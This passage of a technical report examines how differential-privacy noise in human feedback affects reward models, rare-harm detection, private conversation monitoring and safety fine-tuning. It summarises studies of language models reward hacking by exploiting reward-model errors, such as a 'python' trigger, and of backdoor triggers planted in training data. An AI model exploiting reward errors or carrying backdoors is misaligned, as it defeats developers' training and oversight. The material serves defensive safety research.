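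Suppose the phrase "please note" appears in one of the two answers in 20 comparisons and has no effect on people's choices. Answers with the phrase should win about half the time, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points if the labels are true and 24 points if they are flipped at ε = 1 and then corrected for the flips. A dataset contains thousands of such phrases, and a few will look strongly preferred by chance. A reward model that learns these false preferences will give a higher score to any answer that contains those phrases.

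DP-SGD can have a similar effect. In Cho and Sun's private reward model, the noise leaves each weight slightly wrong, so the language model can raise its score by writing text that the reward model overrates.

Optimisation makes such errors worse because it favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose true quality varies among answers with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent of quality and have the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed, the best-scoring of 32 answers scores 2.9 above the mean on average, half from real quality and half from error. That answer is still much better than average, so fixed noise doesn't necessarily make optimisation harmful. The danger comes from errors that are much larger for some kinds of answer, such as those that rarely appear in the training data, than for others.

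Developers can reuse a private reward model without further privacy loss, but it makes the same errors each time. Adding fresh noise to its scores wouldn't remove those errors. Developers could remove them by going back to the private labels and drawing new noise for every score, but each score would add to the privacy loss.

Several experiments are relevant to this inference, but none compares fresh privacy noise with the same amount of noise fixed in a reward model. In the closest one, a variation by Egashira and colleagues, the "python" trigger worked only some of the time, with a new random draw for each answer. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. This supports the claim that fresh randomness makes an error harder to exploit.

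Other experiments show how fixed errors can affect training, but they did not test errors caused by privacy noise. Plesner and colleagues replaced the software tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 0.871 and stayed near that level. Each judge was tested in a single run, and the two differed in more than their error rates.

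Lv and colleagues trained language models on open-ended questions with reward models of different accuracy. Using a reward model that judged about 85% of comparisons correctly gave a net advantage of only 4 percentage points over using one with about 75% accuracy, but 25 points over one with about 65%. Moderate fixed errors were therefore not disastrous over 200 training steps. However, the less accurate reward models had been trained for less time, so their errors may differ from those caused by flipped labels.

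In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) argue that reward over-optimisation, in which a model's score rises while its real quality does not, has two causes: noisy annotations and the tendency of neural networks to learn shortcuts, such as rewarding length or a certain style. Noise and shortcuts interact, so the reward model gives high scores to features that are easy to produce but that people don't really value. They propose a reward model that represents uncertainty in its scores and relies on only a few features. The paper considers noise from ordinary disagreement and error among annotators. Deliberate flips or DP-SGD noise would presumably feed the same process, but this is an inference.

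Random flips may do less harm because they create many small errors, which could be hard for the language model to find, rather than a single obvious trigger like "python". Similarly, in most of the runs where Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept any answer within a certain range of lengths, the false positive rate stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. A KL penalty would also limit how far the model could move towards the reward model's mistakes.

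A direct test would train three language models from the same starting point. The first would receive true rewards, with random flips drawn anew each time a reward is given. The second would use a reward model trained once on labels flipped at the same rate, and the third would use a reward model trained on true labels. If the inference is right, the noisy reward model's scores should exceed a reliable evaluator's by a growing margin as training continues, and that margin should be larger than with the clean reward model.

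Until someone runs such a test, a developer can watch for the same gap by checking the model's current answers against trusted judgements during training. Occasional accurate feedback can also limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier at one step in ten, runs that had levelled off too early improved further. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they needed it at every second step. With human feedback, the equivalent is to collect new comparisons of the model's latest answers and update the reward model. If the comparisons come from new people, the noise is fresh and nobody's privacy loss increases.

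## How privacy noise affects the detection of harmful behaviour

Developers also use private feedback to detect harmful behaviour. They may train a classifier on thousands of harmful answers, estimate how common a known harm is, or watch for a new one that only a few users have reported. The same ε can work well for one of these tasks and very poorly for another. At ε = 1, a trusted data holder can publish a count of the harmful records in a dataset with a typical error of one or two, but someone who sees only that count will almost never notice a harm that occurs once.

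### A harm that appears in only a few records

Suppose an assistant has started advising some Parkinson's patients to stop their dopamine agonist abruptly, which can be dangerous, and $k$ users have reported it. Dataset $D$ contains their reports, and dataset $D'$ replaces them with $k$ harmless records. The developer sees only the output of a private computation, such as a trained model or a table of counts, and applies a test that either raises an alarm or does not. The test is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee also covers its result.

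The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of an alarm on $D$, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of an alarm on $D'$. The datasets differ in $k$ records, so with δ at zero, group privacy gives

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}.$$

Suppose the developer accepts a false positive rate of 1%. With five reports at ε = 0.1, the factor is $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, so the test detects the harm at most 1.65% of the time, which is little better than the false positive rate. At ε = 1, the detection rate is at most 2.7% with one report and 20% with three.

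When kε is large, the formula gives more than 100%, and a second limit matters. Differential privacy bounds the probability of no alarm as well as the probability of an alarm, so each extra report can divide the chance of a miss by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The table applies both limits, one report at a time, to a test with a 1% false positive rate.

| Reports of the harm | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
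|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 4.5% | 20% | 94% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 12% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 7.4% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To allow a 90% chance of detection, the developer needs at least six reports at ε = 1 and 56 at ε = 0.1. A realistic δ of 10⁻⁵ barely changes this, raising the limit on the chance of detection with three reports at ε = 1 by about 0.01 percentage points.

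A simple test nearly reaches these limits. At ε = 1, a trusted party can count the reports, add Laplace noise, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds 3.9. With no reports, the noise alone exceeds 3.9 about 1% of the time. With three reports, the total exceeds 3.9 about 20% of the time, which is the limit. But this test works only if the developer knows in advance what to count. Training a model on the whole dataset spreads the same privacy budget over everything else the model learns, so the model will probably do much worse than this test.

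The unit of privacy determines what counts as $k$. Under user-level privacy, one person who makes 500 attempts to get weapon instructions still counts as $k = 1$, so at ε = 1 no test on the private output can detect that person more than 2.7% of the time. This limit is the intended effect of the guarantee, and it makes private output a poor tool for catching individual attackers. Under label privacy, the limit applies only to what the labels reveal, so anyone who can read the answers can still find the dangerous advice in them.

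The limit also weakens if the harm continues. Suppose three new people report the dangerous advice each week, and the developer publishes a new noisy count at ε = 1 every week. After four weeks, the counts add up to about 12, while the combined noise has a standard deviation of 2.8. A test with a 1% false positive rate then detects the harm about 95% of the time. The extra counts don't increase anyone's privacy loss, because each person appears in only one week's data.

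Privacy noise does not limit what someone with access to the raw reports can detect. A developer who wants to catch rare harms should therefore have a small trusted team read reports directly, and should tell users about this. The privacy guarantee does not cover any findings the team publishes.

The same bound also protects against sabotage. If an attacker adds five poisoned records to the data at ε = 0.1, the probability that training produces any particular bad behaviour can rise by a factor of at most 1.65. But a private training method limits the influence of five honest warnings equally, because it does not distinguish them from poisoned records.

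### Estimating how common a known harm is

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, of which 100 are harmful, and each record has a private yes-or-no flag for harm. With local noise at ε = 1, randomised response reports each flag correctly with probability 0.731 and flips it with probability 0.269. The expected number of records reported as harmful is

$$100 \times 0.731 + 9{,}900 \times 0.269 \approx 73 + 2{,}663 = 2{,}736.$$

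Only 73 of those 2,736 records (2.7%) are truly harmful. A reviewer would have to read about 37 flagged records to find a harmful one, and would never see the 27 harmful records whose flags the noise flipped to "safe".

The total is more useful than the individual flags. The usual correction subtracts the 2,689 flags that flips alone would produce if no record were harmful, which leaves about 46, and divides by $J = 0.462$ to give 100. The random error is large, though. Each reported flag has a variance of 0.731 × 0.269, whichever its true value, so the standard deviation of the estimate is

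$$\frac{\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.731 \times 0.269}}{0.462} \approx \frac{44.3}{0.462} \approx 96.$$

An estimate of 100 with a standard deviation of 96 can't reliably distinguish a harm that affects 1% of records from one that affects none.

With central noise at ε = 1, the Laplace noise on the true total has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, so the published count will usually lie between 97 and 103. That is accurate enough to tell whether the problem is growing, although the count can't be used to identify which records are harmful.

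The gap between local and central noise widens as the harm becomes rarer. To estimate a 1% harm rate with a standard deviation of a tenth of that rate, local noise at ε = 1 requires about 920,000 records. The same relative precision requires about 9 billion records for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 records. With central noise, the dataset only has to contain about 14 harmful records. A developer who needs to track rare harms therefore has a strong reason to use a trusted data holder, even if local noise would be acceptable for training.

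### Private monitoring of real conversations

Developers have to define a harm before they can count it. To find problems nobody has defined, they can group conversations by topic and read descriptions of the groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic presented a system of this kind, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a language model then describes each group while leaving out private details. Clio drops groups with too few different users or conversations, then automatically checks what remains for private information.

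These steps reduce the risk of exposing someone, but they don't provide differential privacy. Suppose the minimum is 20 users and an attacker controls 19 accounts that all discuss the same unusual illness. If the group appears in the results, the attacker learns that at least one other person discussed it.

Urania, a 2025 system by Liu, Cohen and colleagues, replaces these steps with differentially private ones. It groups conversations with a private clustering method and uses noisy counts to choose keywords for each group. A language model then writes each group's description from the keywords alone, so the description is post-processing.

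Private systems also need a minimum group size, because the mere appearance of a topic can reveal that someone discussed it. A standard method adds Laplace noise to each topic's count and publishes the topic only if the result exceeds a threshold. If each person contributes to one topic, and the guarantee covers adding or removing one person, the threshold is

$$1 + \frac{\ln\big(1/(2\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

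At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 14 people. A topic that 18 people discussed will appear 99% of the time, while one that three people discussed will appear less than once in 100,000 attempts. At ε = 0.1, the threshold rises to 132. These figures illustrate the general method and are not Urania's settings.

Clustering can also hide a harm before any threshold applies. It might put three conversations about stopping a Parkinson's drug into a group of 4,000 about side effects, and the group's description would almost certainly not mention them. Smaller groups would make such conversations easier to see, but more groups would then fall below the threshold.

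Some designs hide rare events deliberately. *AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes leaving out any event below a chosen frequency, because reporting it could too easily identify people, and applying randomised response to the rest. In a toy simulation with 1,000 users, the cut-off was 1%. With that cut-off, a harm that affected 1 in 400 users would stay hidden however large the service was, even if that meant 2,500 people out of a million. The threshold of 14 people avoids this problem because it doesn't grow with the number of users.

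AlignDP's protection for rare events is also weaker than described. The paper calls it equivalent to ε = 0, but gives an upper limit of $e^{-2n(\alpha-\mu)^2}$ on the chance of distinguishing a rare event, where $n$ is the number of users, α the cut-off and μ the event's frequency. For the rare categories in the paper's simulation, that limit is 89%. A developer who adopts this design could miss rare harms without gaining strong privacy.

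### Rare classes under DP-SGD

When thousands of records show a harm, group privacy hardly limits what a model can learn about it. For 5,000 examples at ε = 0.1, the group privacy bound kε is 500. How well the model learns about the harm then depends on the training algorithm, and DP-SGD is particularly bad at learning rare classes.

In the classic demonstration, *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. The table shows its accuracy on 8s under different kinds of training.

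| Training | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise, ε = 6.23 | 77% |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which kept all its training examples, fell only from 99% to 98% when the researchers added both clipping and noise. The network had only 50 examples of the digit 8 and could not learn it at any ε below 10.

Most of the damage comes from clipping and noise combined. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. The network kept getting them wrong, so their gradients grew long, with an average length that reached 170 and never fell below 110. Without clipping, such gradients are large enough to overcome the noise. Clipping cut each one to length 1, so the 8s in a batch could contribute a total length of at most 3, while the noise had a length of about 525 across the network's 431,000 parameters.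 The network could still learn the common digits despite the noise because each had about 28 images per batch.

This failure barely changes overall accuracy. The 8s made up 0.9% of the training data, so in a test set with the same proportions, a 20-point drop in accuracy on them lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Training a federated language model produced a similar pattern. The private and ordinary models both predicted about 18% of next words correctly, but the private model used a narrower vocabulary and did worse for people with moderately large vocabularies.

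In a test on photographs of plants and animals, the private model did well on reptiles although they were relatively rare, so the number of examples wasn't the only thing that affected its performance. A model trained with privacy noise may therefore still detect a harm with few examples if that harm is easy to recognise.

Oversampling is the usual remedy for a rare class, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that it invalidates DP-SGD's privacy accounting. As with the repeated survey questions, copying each harmful record ten times can multiply its ε by up to ten. Larger batches narrowed the gap in their experiments but increased ε. Their networks were small, and a classifier built on a modern language model already knows far more about unusual text, so the drop from 97% to 77% is a poor estimate of the drop to expect today. However, DP-SGD still uses the clipping and noise that caused the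 drop by acting on a few long gradients.

*Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2022) later compared three private generators and found unequal effects in synthetic data too. PrivBayes, which builds its data from noisy counts, made minority classes larger as ε fell, probably in part because it sets negative counts to zero, which raises small counts on average. PATE-GAN, in which several models trained on separate parts of the data vote on what looks real, usually made minority classes smaller. When the researchers reduced the digit 8 to a tenth of its normal frequency, PATE-GAN produced no 8s at all, even without privacy noise.

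Classifiers trained on the synthetic data generally lost more accuracy on minority classes, whether those classes had grown or shrunk. Having more examples of a class therefore doesn't mean that a classifier will recognise it better. Counting a harm in private synthetic data is also an unreliable way to estimate how common it is, because a rare harm could seem more common than it is or vanish entirely, depending on the generator.

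Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, found that many methods for measuring a model's uncertainty get worse under differential privacy. This can make it harder to use a private classifier's uncertainty to pick out unusual cases for human review. One method, which compares predictions from different stages of a single training run, remained robust. It also needs no extra privacy budget, since the accounting for DP-SGD already covers every intermediate version of the model.

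Private models can give wrong predictions with high confidence on outliers. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 ordinary chemistry questions and five dangerous requests that look like homework. Those five labels can barely affect a private classifier, so it classifies a similar request as homework and may score it as 99% safe. If reviewers see only low-confidence cases, they will miss this request.

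### Why the same noise can expose anomalies

*Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) found that private training can make unusual records easier to spot. The experiment trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, on handwritten digits mixed with a small share of letters. A badly reconstructed image is probably an outlier, but a network trained in the ordinary way can memorise the letters and reconstruct them well, which hides them. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 means that every letter has a larger reconstruction error than every digit.

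| Training | 0.1% letters | 0.5% letters | 5% letters | 10% letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 92.1 | 84.3 | 72.2 |
| Clipping only | 99.9 | 98.3 | 83.9 | 77.8 |
| Noise σ = 1 | 100 | 98.3 | 94.9 | 81.9 |
| Noise σ = 10 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 96.6 | 97.1 |
| Noise σ = 50 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 86.6 | 88.5 |

The best noise level rises with the share of outliers, here letters mixed in with digits, because more outliers have more influence on training. Too much noise also stops the network from learning what a digit looks like. Du and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this tradeoff. One term grows as $e^{c\varepsilon}$ for $c$ outliers, the factor from group privacy, while another grows as ε shrinks, since the added noise slows learning. The bound explains the direction of the effect but can't be used to choose ε, because with 60,000 training examples it guarantees nothing unless ε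 is below about 0.0015.

They also tested backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in training data. The attacker changed four pixels in the corner of 1% of the images and gave those images the wrong label. After ordinary training, the trigger worked 97% of the time, and the detection score was 27. With clipping alone, the trigger worked 0.35% of the time and the score rose to 92, while accuracy on normal images fell by about one point. Adding noise raised the score to 95 at most, so most of the benefit came from clipping. The main backdoor runs used too little noise (σ of 0.1 or less) to give meaningful privacy.

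In a test on computer logs, private training reduced missed anomalies from 619 to 383, out of 16,838, and false alarms from 833 to 762. The private model probably stopped memorising rare sequences and gave unlikely events lower probabilities in general. The improvement can't have come from ignoring anomalies in the training data, because every training log in this test was normal.

These findings are compatible with the damage to rare classes. Du and colleagues write that they exploit the same phenomenon as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, which is that the private model fits rare records badly. This causes mistakes when the model has to label those records, but it helps when someone uses the size of the model's error to find strange records.

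They don't contradict the group privacy limit either, because that limit applies to someone who sees only the private output, while an anomaly detector also examines the suspicious record itself. The private model learns what is normal from many records, and the detector checks how far the suspicious record departs from it. Du and colleagues state that their detection step does not protect the records it examines.

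Harmful requests that the private classifier misses are easier to detect when they have labels to compare with its predictions. For example, the five dangerous requests that look like homework are labelled "harmful" in the training data, but the classifier predicts "safe". Their loss is therefore high, and a trusted reviewer could find them by reading the records with the highest loss. When a new request like these arrives, the classifier lets it through, and there is no label from which to measure the error.

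Label noise makes even the first check much harder. Randomised response at ε = 1 flips about 2,700 of 10,000 labels, and each flipped label contradicts a classifier that has learned the true pattern. A reviewer looking for five rare harms among the contradictions would mostly find flipped labels. A developer who wants to use high losses to find rare harms should therefore keep accurate labels with a trusted party and add noise to the gradients.

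### Safety results when labels are noisy

None of these experiments trained a language model on preferences. The nearest evidence for safety training comes from studies that deliberately corrupted preference labels. The corruption was meant to imitate careless or biased annotators, not to protect privacy, but a known corruption rate has an equivalent ε.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2. Annotators of that dataset rate each pair of answers on a seven-level scale, from much worse to much better. The researchers replaced a share of the ratings with random ones, then tested the model on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. This kind of replacement is randomised response with seven options. If a share ρ of ratings is replaced,

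$$\varepsilon = \ln\left(1 + \frac{7(1-\rho)}{\rho}\right).$$

| Ratings replaced | Equivalent ε | Safety | Difficult chat | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No privacy | 89.7% | 72.8% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 3.1 | 88.5% | 67.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 87.8% | 63.6% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 74.3% | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 0 | 48.0% | 44.1% | 53.2% |

The safety score is almost unchanged with half of the ratings replaced. With three quarters replaced, the model keeps about 60% of its lead over guessing, which would score about 50%. However, individual scores vary a lot, so differences of a few points in the table may be chance. For example, when the researchers moved every rating up or down by one level, the reasoning score rose from 80% to 88%, which is unlikely to be a real benefit of noise.

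Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal than other preferences. The starting model may also explain part of the result. It was already instruction-tuned and probably represented refusals and harmful answers very differently, so it needed only enough correct ratings to learn which to score higher. It would not already represent a new or subtle harm so distinctly.

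Replacing labels at random adds less noise than flipping the same share of them. A random yes-or-no label is still correct half of the time, so replacing 50% of labels is the same as flipping 25% and keeps half of the signal, whereas flipping 50% removes all of it. A developer who reads that a method tolerates "50% noise" therefore needs to check whether the researchers replaced or flipped labels. The ε also depends on the number of options, and replacing half of the labels corresponds to ε = 1.1 with two options and 2.1 with seven.

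In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 40% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a safety preference dataset, and tested the trained models on clean data. The highest flip rate corresponds to ε = 0.41. Ordinary DPO deteriorated markedly as the flip rate rose, while their own method, ShaPO, held up better at every rate. The paper shows these results only as a plot of average win rates. At regular intervals, ShaPO measures the loss after a small, harmful change to the parts of the network most closely linked to safety, and trains the model to withstand that change.

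The version of ShaPO that resisted flips best isn't suitable for private labels as tested. It takes guidance from a separate reward model that other researchers had trained on PKU-SafeRLHF without the added flips, so information from the unflipped labels could reach the language model through the reward model. If those labels were private, the developer would also have to train the reward model privately, which would make its guidance less accurate.

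ShaPO's advantage also depends on the loss it builds on. When no labels were flipped, Yang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B 26.6% of the time after training with ordinary DPO, and 27.3% when they added the version of ShaPO that needs no reward model. On four other safety benchmarks, the average fell from 28.8% to 26.3%. Replacing DPO with a loss that corrects for flipped labels made a much larger difference, reducing the rate on the original dataset to 6.6%, even though the researchers had flipped no labels. These tests reward refusal, so a loss that pushes the model harder towards refusing will score well. They don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

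In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to predict whether an answer in PKU-SafeRLHF was severely harmful, with 20% of the labels flipped (ε = 1.39). Models trained the ordinary way explained 64% of the variation in the clean test labels, compared with 77% for models trained with their method, SelectiveRM. SelectiveRM compares each label with predictions for similar texts and leaves out the labels that fit worst, up to roughly the estimated share of wrong labels.

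Part of this improvement comes from correcting for shrinkage. A model that fits labels with 20% flips learns to predict about 80% where the truth is 100%, and 20% where it is zero, an error of 0.2 in both cases. SelectiveRM reduced the average error from 0.273 to 0.074, a drop of almost exactly 0.2. A standard correction for the flip rate reduced it to 0.113 but explained only 67% of the variation, so SelectiveRM seems to do more than correct for shrinkage.

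The gains were smaller once a language model had trained on the rewards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, rose from 72.7% with the ordinary reward model to 74.5% with SelectiveRM. For LLaMA2-7B, it rose from 95.3% to 96.5%. Training lasted only 20 steps, and the comparison has no reward model trained on clean labels, so it doesn't measure how much the flips reduced safety.

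Leaving out labels that disagree with those of similar texts is risky when harms are rare. If five dangerous requests look like homework, their correct labels will disagree with those of thousands of similar texts, just as flipped labels do, and SelectiveRM could discard all five. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct labels agree with those of similar texts more often than wrong ones do. That assumption is reasonable for most of a dataset, but less so for subtle harms, which resemble harmless texts.

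An average safety score would hardly show the loss. Suppose a test has 980 cases of common harms and 20 of a rare one, and accuracy stays at 90% on the common harms but falls from 80% to 50% on the rare one. The average falls only from 89.8% to 89.2%, which is less than the chance variation in the RewardBench results. None of the three studies of safety labels reports results by type of harm under noise, although PKU-SafeRLHF sorts its records into 19 categories. Their high averages are good evidence that models can learn from noisy labels to refuse common harmful requests, but they provide almost no evidence about harm recall for rare categories.

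## Setting a noise level for safety fine-tuning

A private model can score well on average and still miss rare harms, so a developer needs a way to choose ε that accounts for those harms. Federated learning has rules for choosing noise, but most concern average performance on common tasks, so a developer should check each one before using it on safety feedback.

### Which federated rules apply to human feedback

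Recruiting more people reduces the damage from noise in both settings, but at different rates. In Gu and colleagues' relation, doubling the number of clients allows half the ε at the same loss. With randomised response, halving a small ε requires about four times as many labels to offset the added noise. The new people also have to label relevant comparisons. If 2% of comparisons concern severe harm, only 200 of 10,000 extra comparisons will do so, and at ε = 1 those 200 are worth at most 43 labelled without noise.

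Gu and colleagues also trade training rounds against noise, because every extra round uses some of the privacy budget. The same trade exists for a reward model trained with DP-SGD. With $N$ records, batches of $B$ and $T$ steps, ε grows roughly as $B\sqrt{T}/(N\sigma)$. Suppose the loss has the same form as in federated learning, $1/T + k(\sigma/B)^2$. The best settings again make the two terms equal:

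$$k\,T\left(\frac{\sigma}{B}\right)^2 = 1.$$

With twice as many records, a developer could then halve ε without increasing the loss. This is an inference from the federated formula, and the developer would have to estimate $k$ on public preference data.

This trade-off doesn't arise when labels are flipped once before training, because extra passes don't increase their ε. Gu and colleagues found that the best settings hardly changed when clients made 5, 10 or 20 local passes before each upload. Those passes didn't affect ε either, because each client added noise only to the upload.

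Larger batches average out noise only if the noise has a mean of zero. Plain label flipping causes an error in the DPO gradient, which Jiang and colleagues split into a random part that shrinks as the batch grows and a bias that doesn't. The table gives both at ε = 1 for the start of training, when each record should push the model towards the preferred answer with a strength of 0.5. The table assumes all records in the batch push in the same direction.

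| Batch size | Plain flipping: bias | Plain flipping: random error | Corrected loss: bias | Corrected loss: random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 6,400 | 0.27 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.012 |

With plain flipping, the average push is only 0.23 at any batch size. The corrected loss has twice the random error, which larger batches reduce. But larger batches don't add information to a fixed dataset, because they also mean fewer steps per pass.

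Most federated studies use a single measure of utility, which can be badly misleading when the cases that matter are rare. *iGRAIL* (2026) compares a private federated health system with ordinary federated learning on 100,000 patient records, of which 8.5% are positive for diabetes.

| Measure on test patients | Ordinary federated learning | iGRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 62.6% |
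| False positive rate | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| AUROC | 0.977 | 0.945 |

The private system misses about 640 of the 1,700 positive cases in the test set, while the ordinary one misses about 170. The private system has higher accuracy, but a model that never diagnosed diabetes would be 91.5% accurate. At the same threshold of 0.5, the private system flags far fewer people, both with and without diabetes. Its lower AUROC suggests that it is also worse at telling the two groups apart. The private system also trained on synthetic records and weighted its clients differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of noise.

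Different measures can give conflicting results even without rare cases. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* reports that, on public opinion questions, a model's similarity to human answers rose from 0.75 at ε = 1 to 0.84 without noise. But models trained with large privacy budgets were overconfident, putting an average of 75% of their probability on their top answer, compared with a target of 58%. Strong privacy kept the figure below 51%. Jiang and colleagues' curve for Anthropic-HH rises steadily across ε = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, but it shows only averages, not results by type of harm.

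In reinforcement learning, performance can collapse suddenly as noise increases, as Llama's did in the maths experiments of Lv and colleagues. Many developers expect a smooth decline, so they test a few privacy budgets and estimate the rest. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should instead run the whole training process at the chosen ε, with several random seeds.

### Choosing ε step by step

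The developer should first decide whose data to protect and where to add the noise, then set the largest ε that anyone in the data should have to accept. If people contribute more than one record, this limit has to apply to each person's total. In the survey study, for example, ε = 1 per answer adds up to ε = 94 for someone who answers all 94 questions.

Next, the developer should set a minimum harm recall for each category of harm, along with a maximum false positive rate. For example, a reward model might have to identify at least 90% of answers that recommend stopping a medicine dangerously fast, while flagging at most 1% of safe answers. The minimum should be higher where a missed case could do more damage. The developer should write these numbers down before seeing any results, because it is easy to justify whatever recall a convenient ε gives.

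The developer can then draw the curve on public or synthetic data without using the privacy budget, although generating synthetic data from the private records does count towards it. With PKU-SafeRLHF, for instance, the developer should remove records until each of its 19 categories of harm is as rare as in the private data, add the planned noise, and train at several values of ε.

Each privacy budget needs its own tuning. In the survey study, the learning rate for DP-SGD was 50 times the rate for label noise. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that DP-SGD harms some groups more than others mainly when developers reuse settings tuned without privacy. That finding concerned another measure of performance, and the paper questions whether it also holds for accuracy. Retuning is therefore worthwhile, but it may not remove the gap between common and rare harms.

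The curve is easier to interpret alongside two baselines, a model trained on the same data without noise and the starting model without any preference training. If recall is the same at every ε, the baselines show whether the private models learned nearly everything or almost nothing.

The developer should plot harm recall for each category beside average accuracy, and choose the smallest ε at which every category meets its minimum recall, even at the low end of the confidence interval. This ε must also be below the ceiling set at the start.

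When no public data resemble the private feedback, the search has to use the feedback itself. The noise-reduction method in *Accuracy First* keeps the extra privacy loss small because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of privacy levels searched. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) gives one definition of the resulting "ex-post" guarantee, in which the probability that the actual privacy loss exceeds the bound reported with the result is at most δ. The developer should still tell people the ceiling on privacy loss in advance.

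If no ε is acceptable, the developer can collect more labels in the failing category or change where the noise is added, for example by having a trusted data holder add it instead of people's phones.

A different algorithm may also help. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives bounds in which groups with longer gradients lose more to clipping and the model learns their features less well. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) addresses this by setting a minimum for a clipping threshold that adjusts during training. Without that minimum, the threshold can shrink as the model learns the common cases, so training clips the hard cases more and more severely. The paper reports better accuracy on the worst class, even when the tuning was private. Its tests did not involve preference training, so a developer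 would need to check whether the benefit carries over.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 50,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 concern severe harm, and plans to apply random flipping once to each label at ε = 1. The developer has already trained models on public data with different numbers of clean severe-harm comparisons, and harm recall reached the required minimum with 500.

The share of information that survives flipping is at most $J^2$, or 0.214 at ε = 1. The 1,000 noisy pairs are therefore worth at most about 214 clean ones, less than half of what the developer needs. For 1,000 pairs to be worth 500, $J^2$ must be 0.5, which gives

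$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{1+\sqrt{0.5}}{1-\sqrt{0.5}} \approx 1.76.$$

At this ε, someone who starts out 50% sure of an annotator's choice could become 85% sure, compared with 73% at ε = 1. If that privacy risk is too high, the developer can keep ε at 1 and increase the number of severe-harm pairs to about 2,340. This would take only 1,340 new comparisons if the developer used prompts written about severe harm. With the same mix of prompts as before, the whole dataset would have to grow to about 117,000 comparisons.

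These figures assume one label per person. If each annotator instead supplies 50 labels under a total privacy budget of ε = 5, each label gets ε = 0.1, and it takes about 400 noisy labels to match one clean label. The 1,000 severe-harm pairs are then equivalent to 2.5 clean pairs. Tighter accounting with a small δ would reduce the number of noisy labels needed to match a clean one, but it would still be above 100.

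Asking each person for fewer labels works much better. The table shows how much information one person can provide with a total budget of 5.

| Labels per person | ε per label | Equivalent clean labels per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

Two labels per person are best here. If 2% of comparisons concern severe harm, the developer would need about 17,400 people who give two labels each, or about 200,000 people who give 50 each. Recruiting even 17,400 people may be impractical, in which case it makes sense to use a trusted party and central noise.

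These figures assume people are evenly split between the two answers, which is the best case for the label multiplier, but people usually agree about severe harm. If 90% of them prefer the safer answer, the original 1,000 pairs at ε = 1 are worth about 89 clean pairs for estimating how strong the preference is. With 99% agreement, they are worth about 11. Learning only which answer people prefer takes far fewer labels, so the model's recall may be better than these numbers suggest. The calculation can rule out an unworkable plan, but the developer still has to measure the recall of a model trained on noisy labels.

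### A weaker guarantee for severe harms

The developer could also raise ε only for severe-harm labels. In the worked example, this would mean using ε = 1.76 for those 1,000 labels and keeping ε = 1 for the other 49,000. The severe-harm labels would then be equivalent to 500 clean pairs, and 98% of all labels would keep the stronger privacy guarantee.

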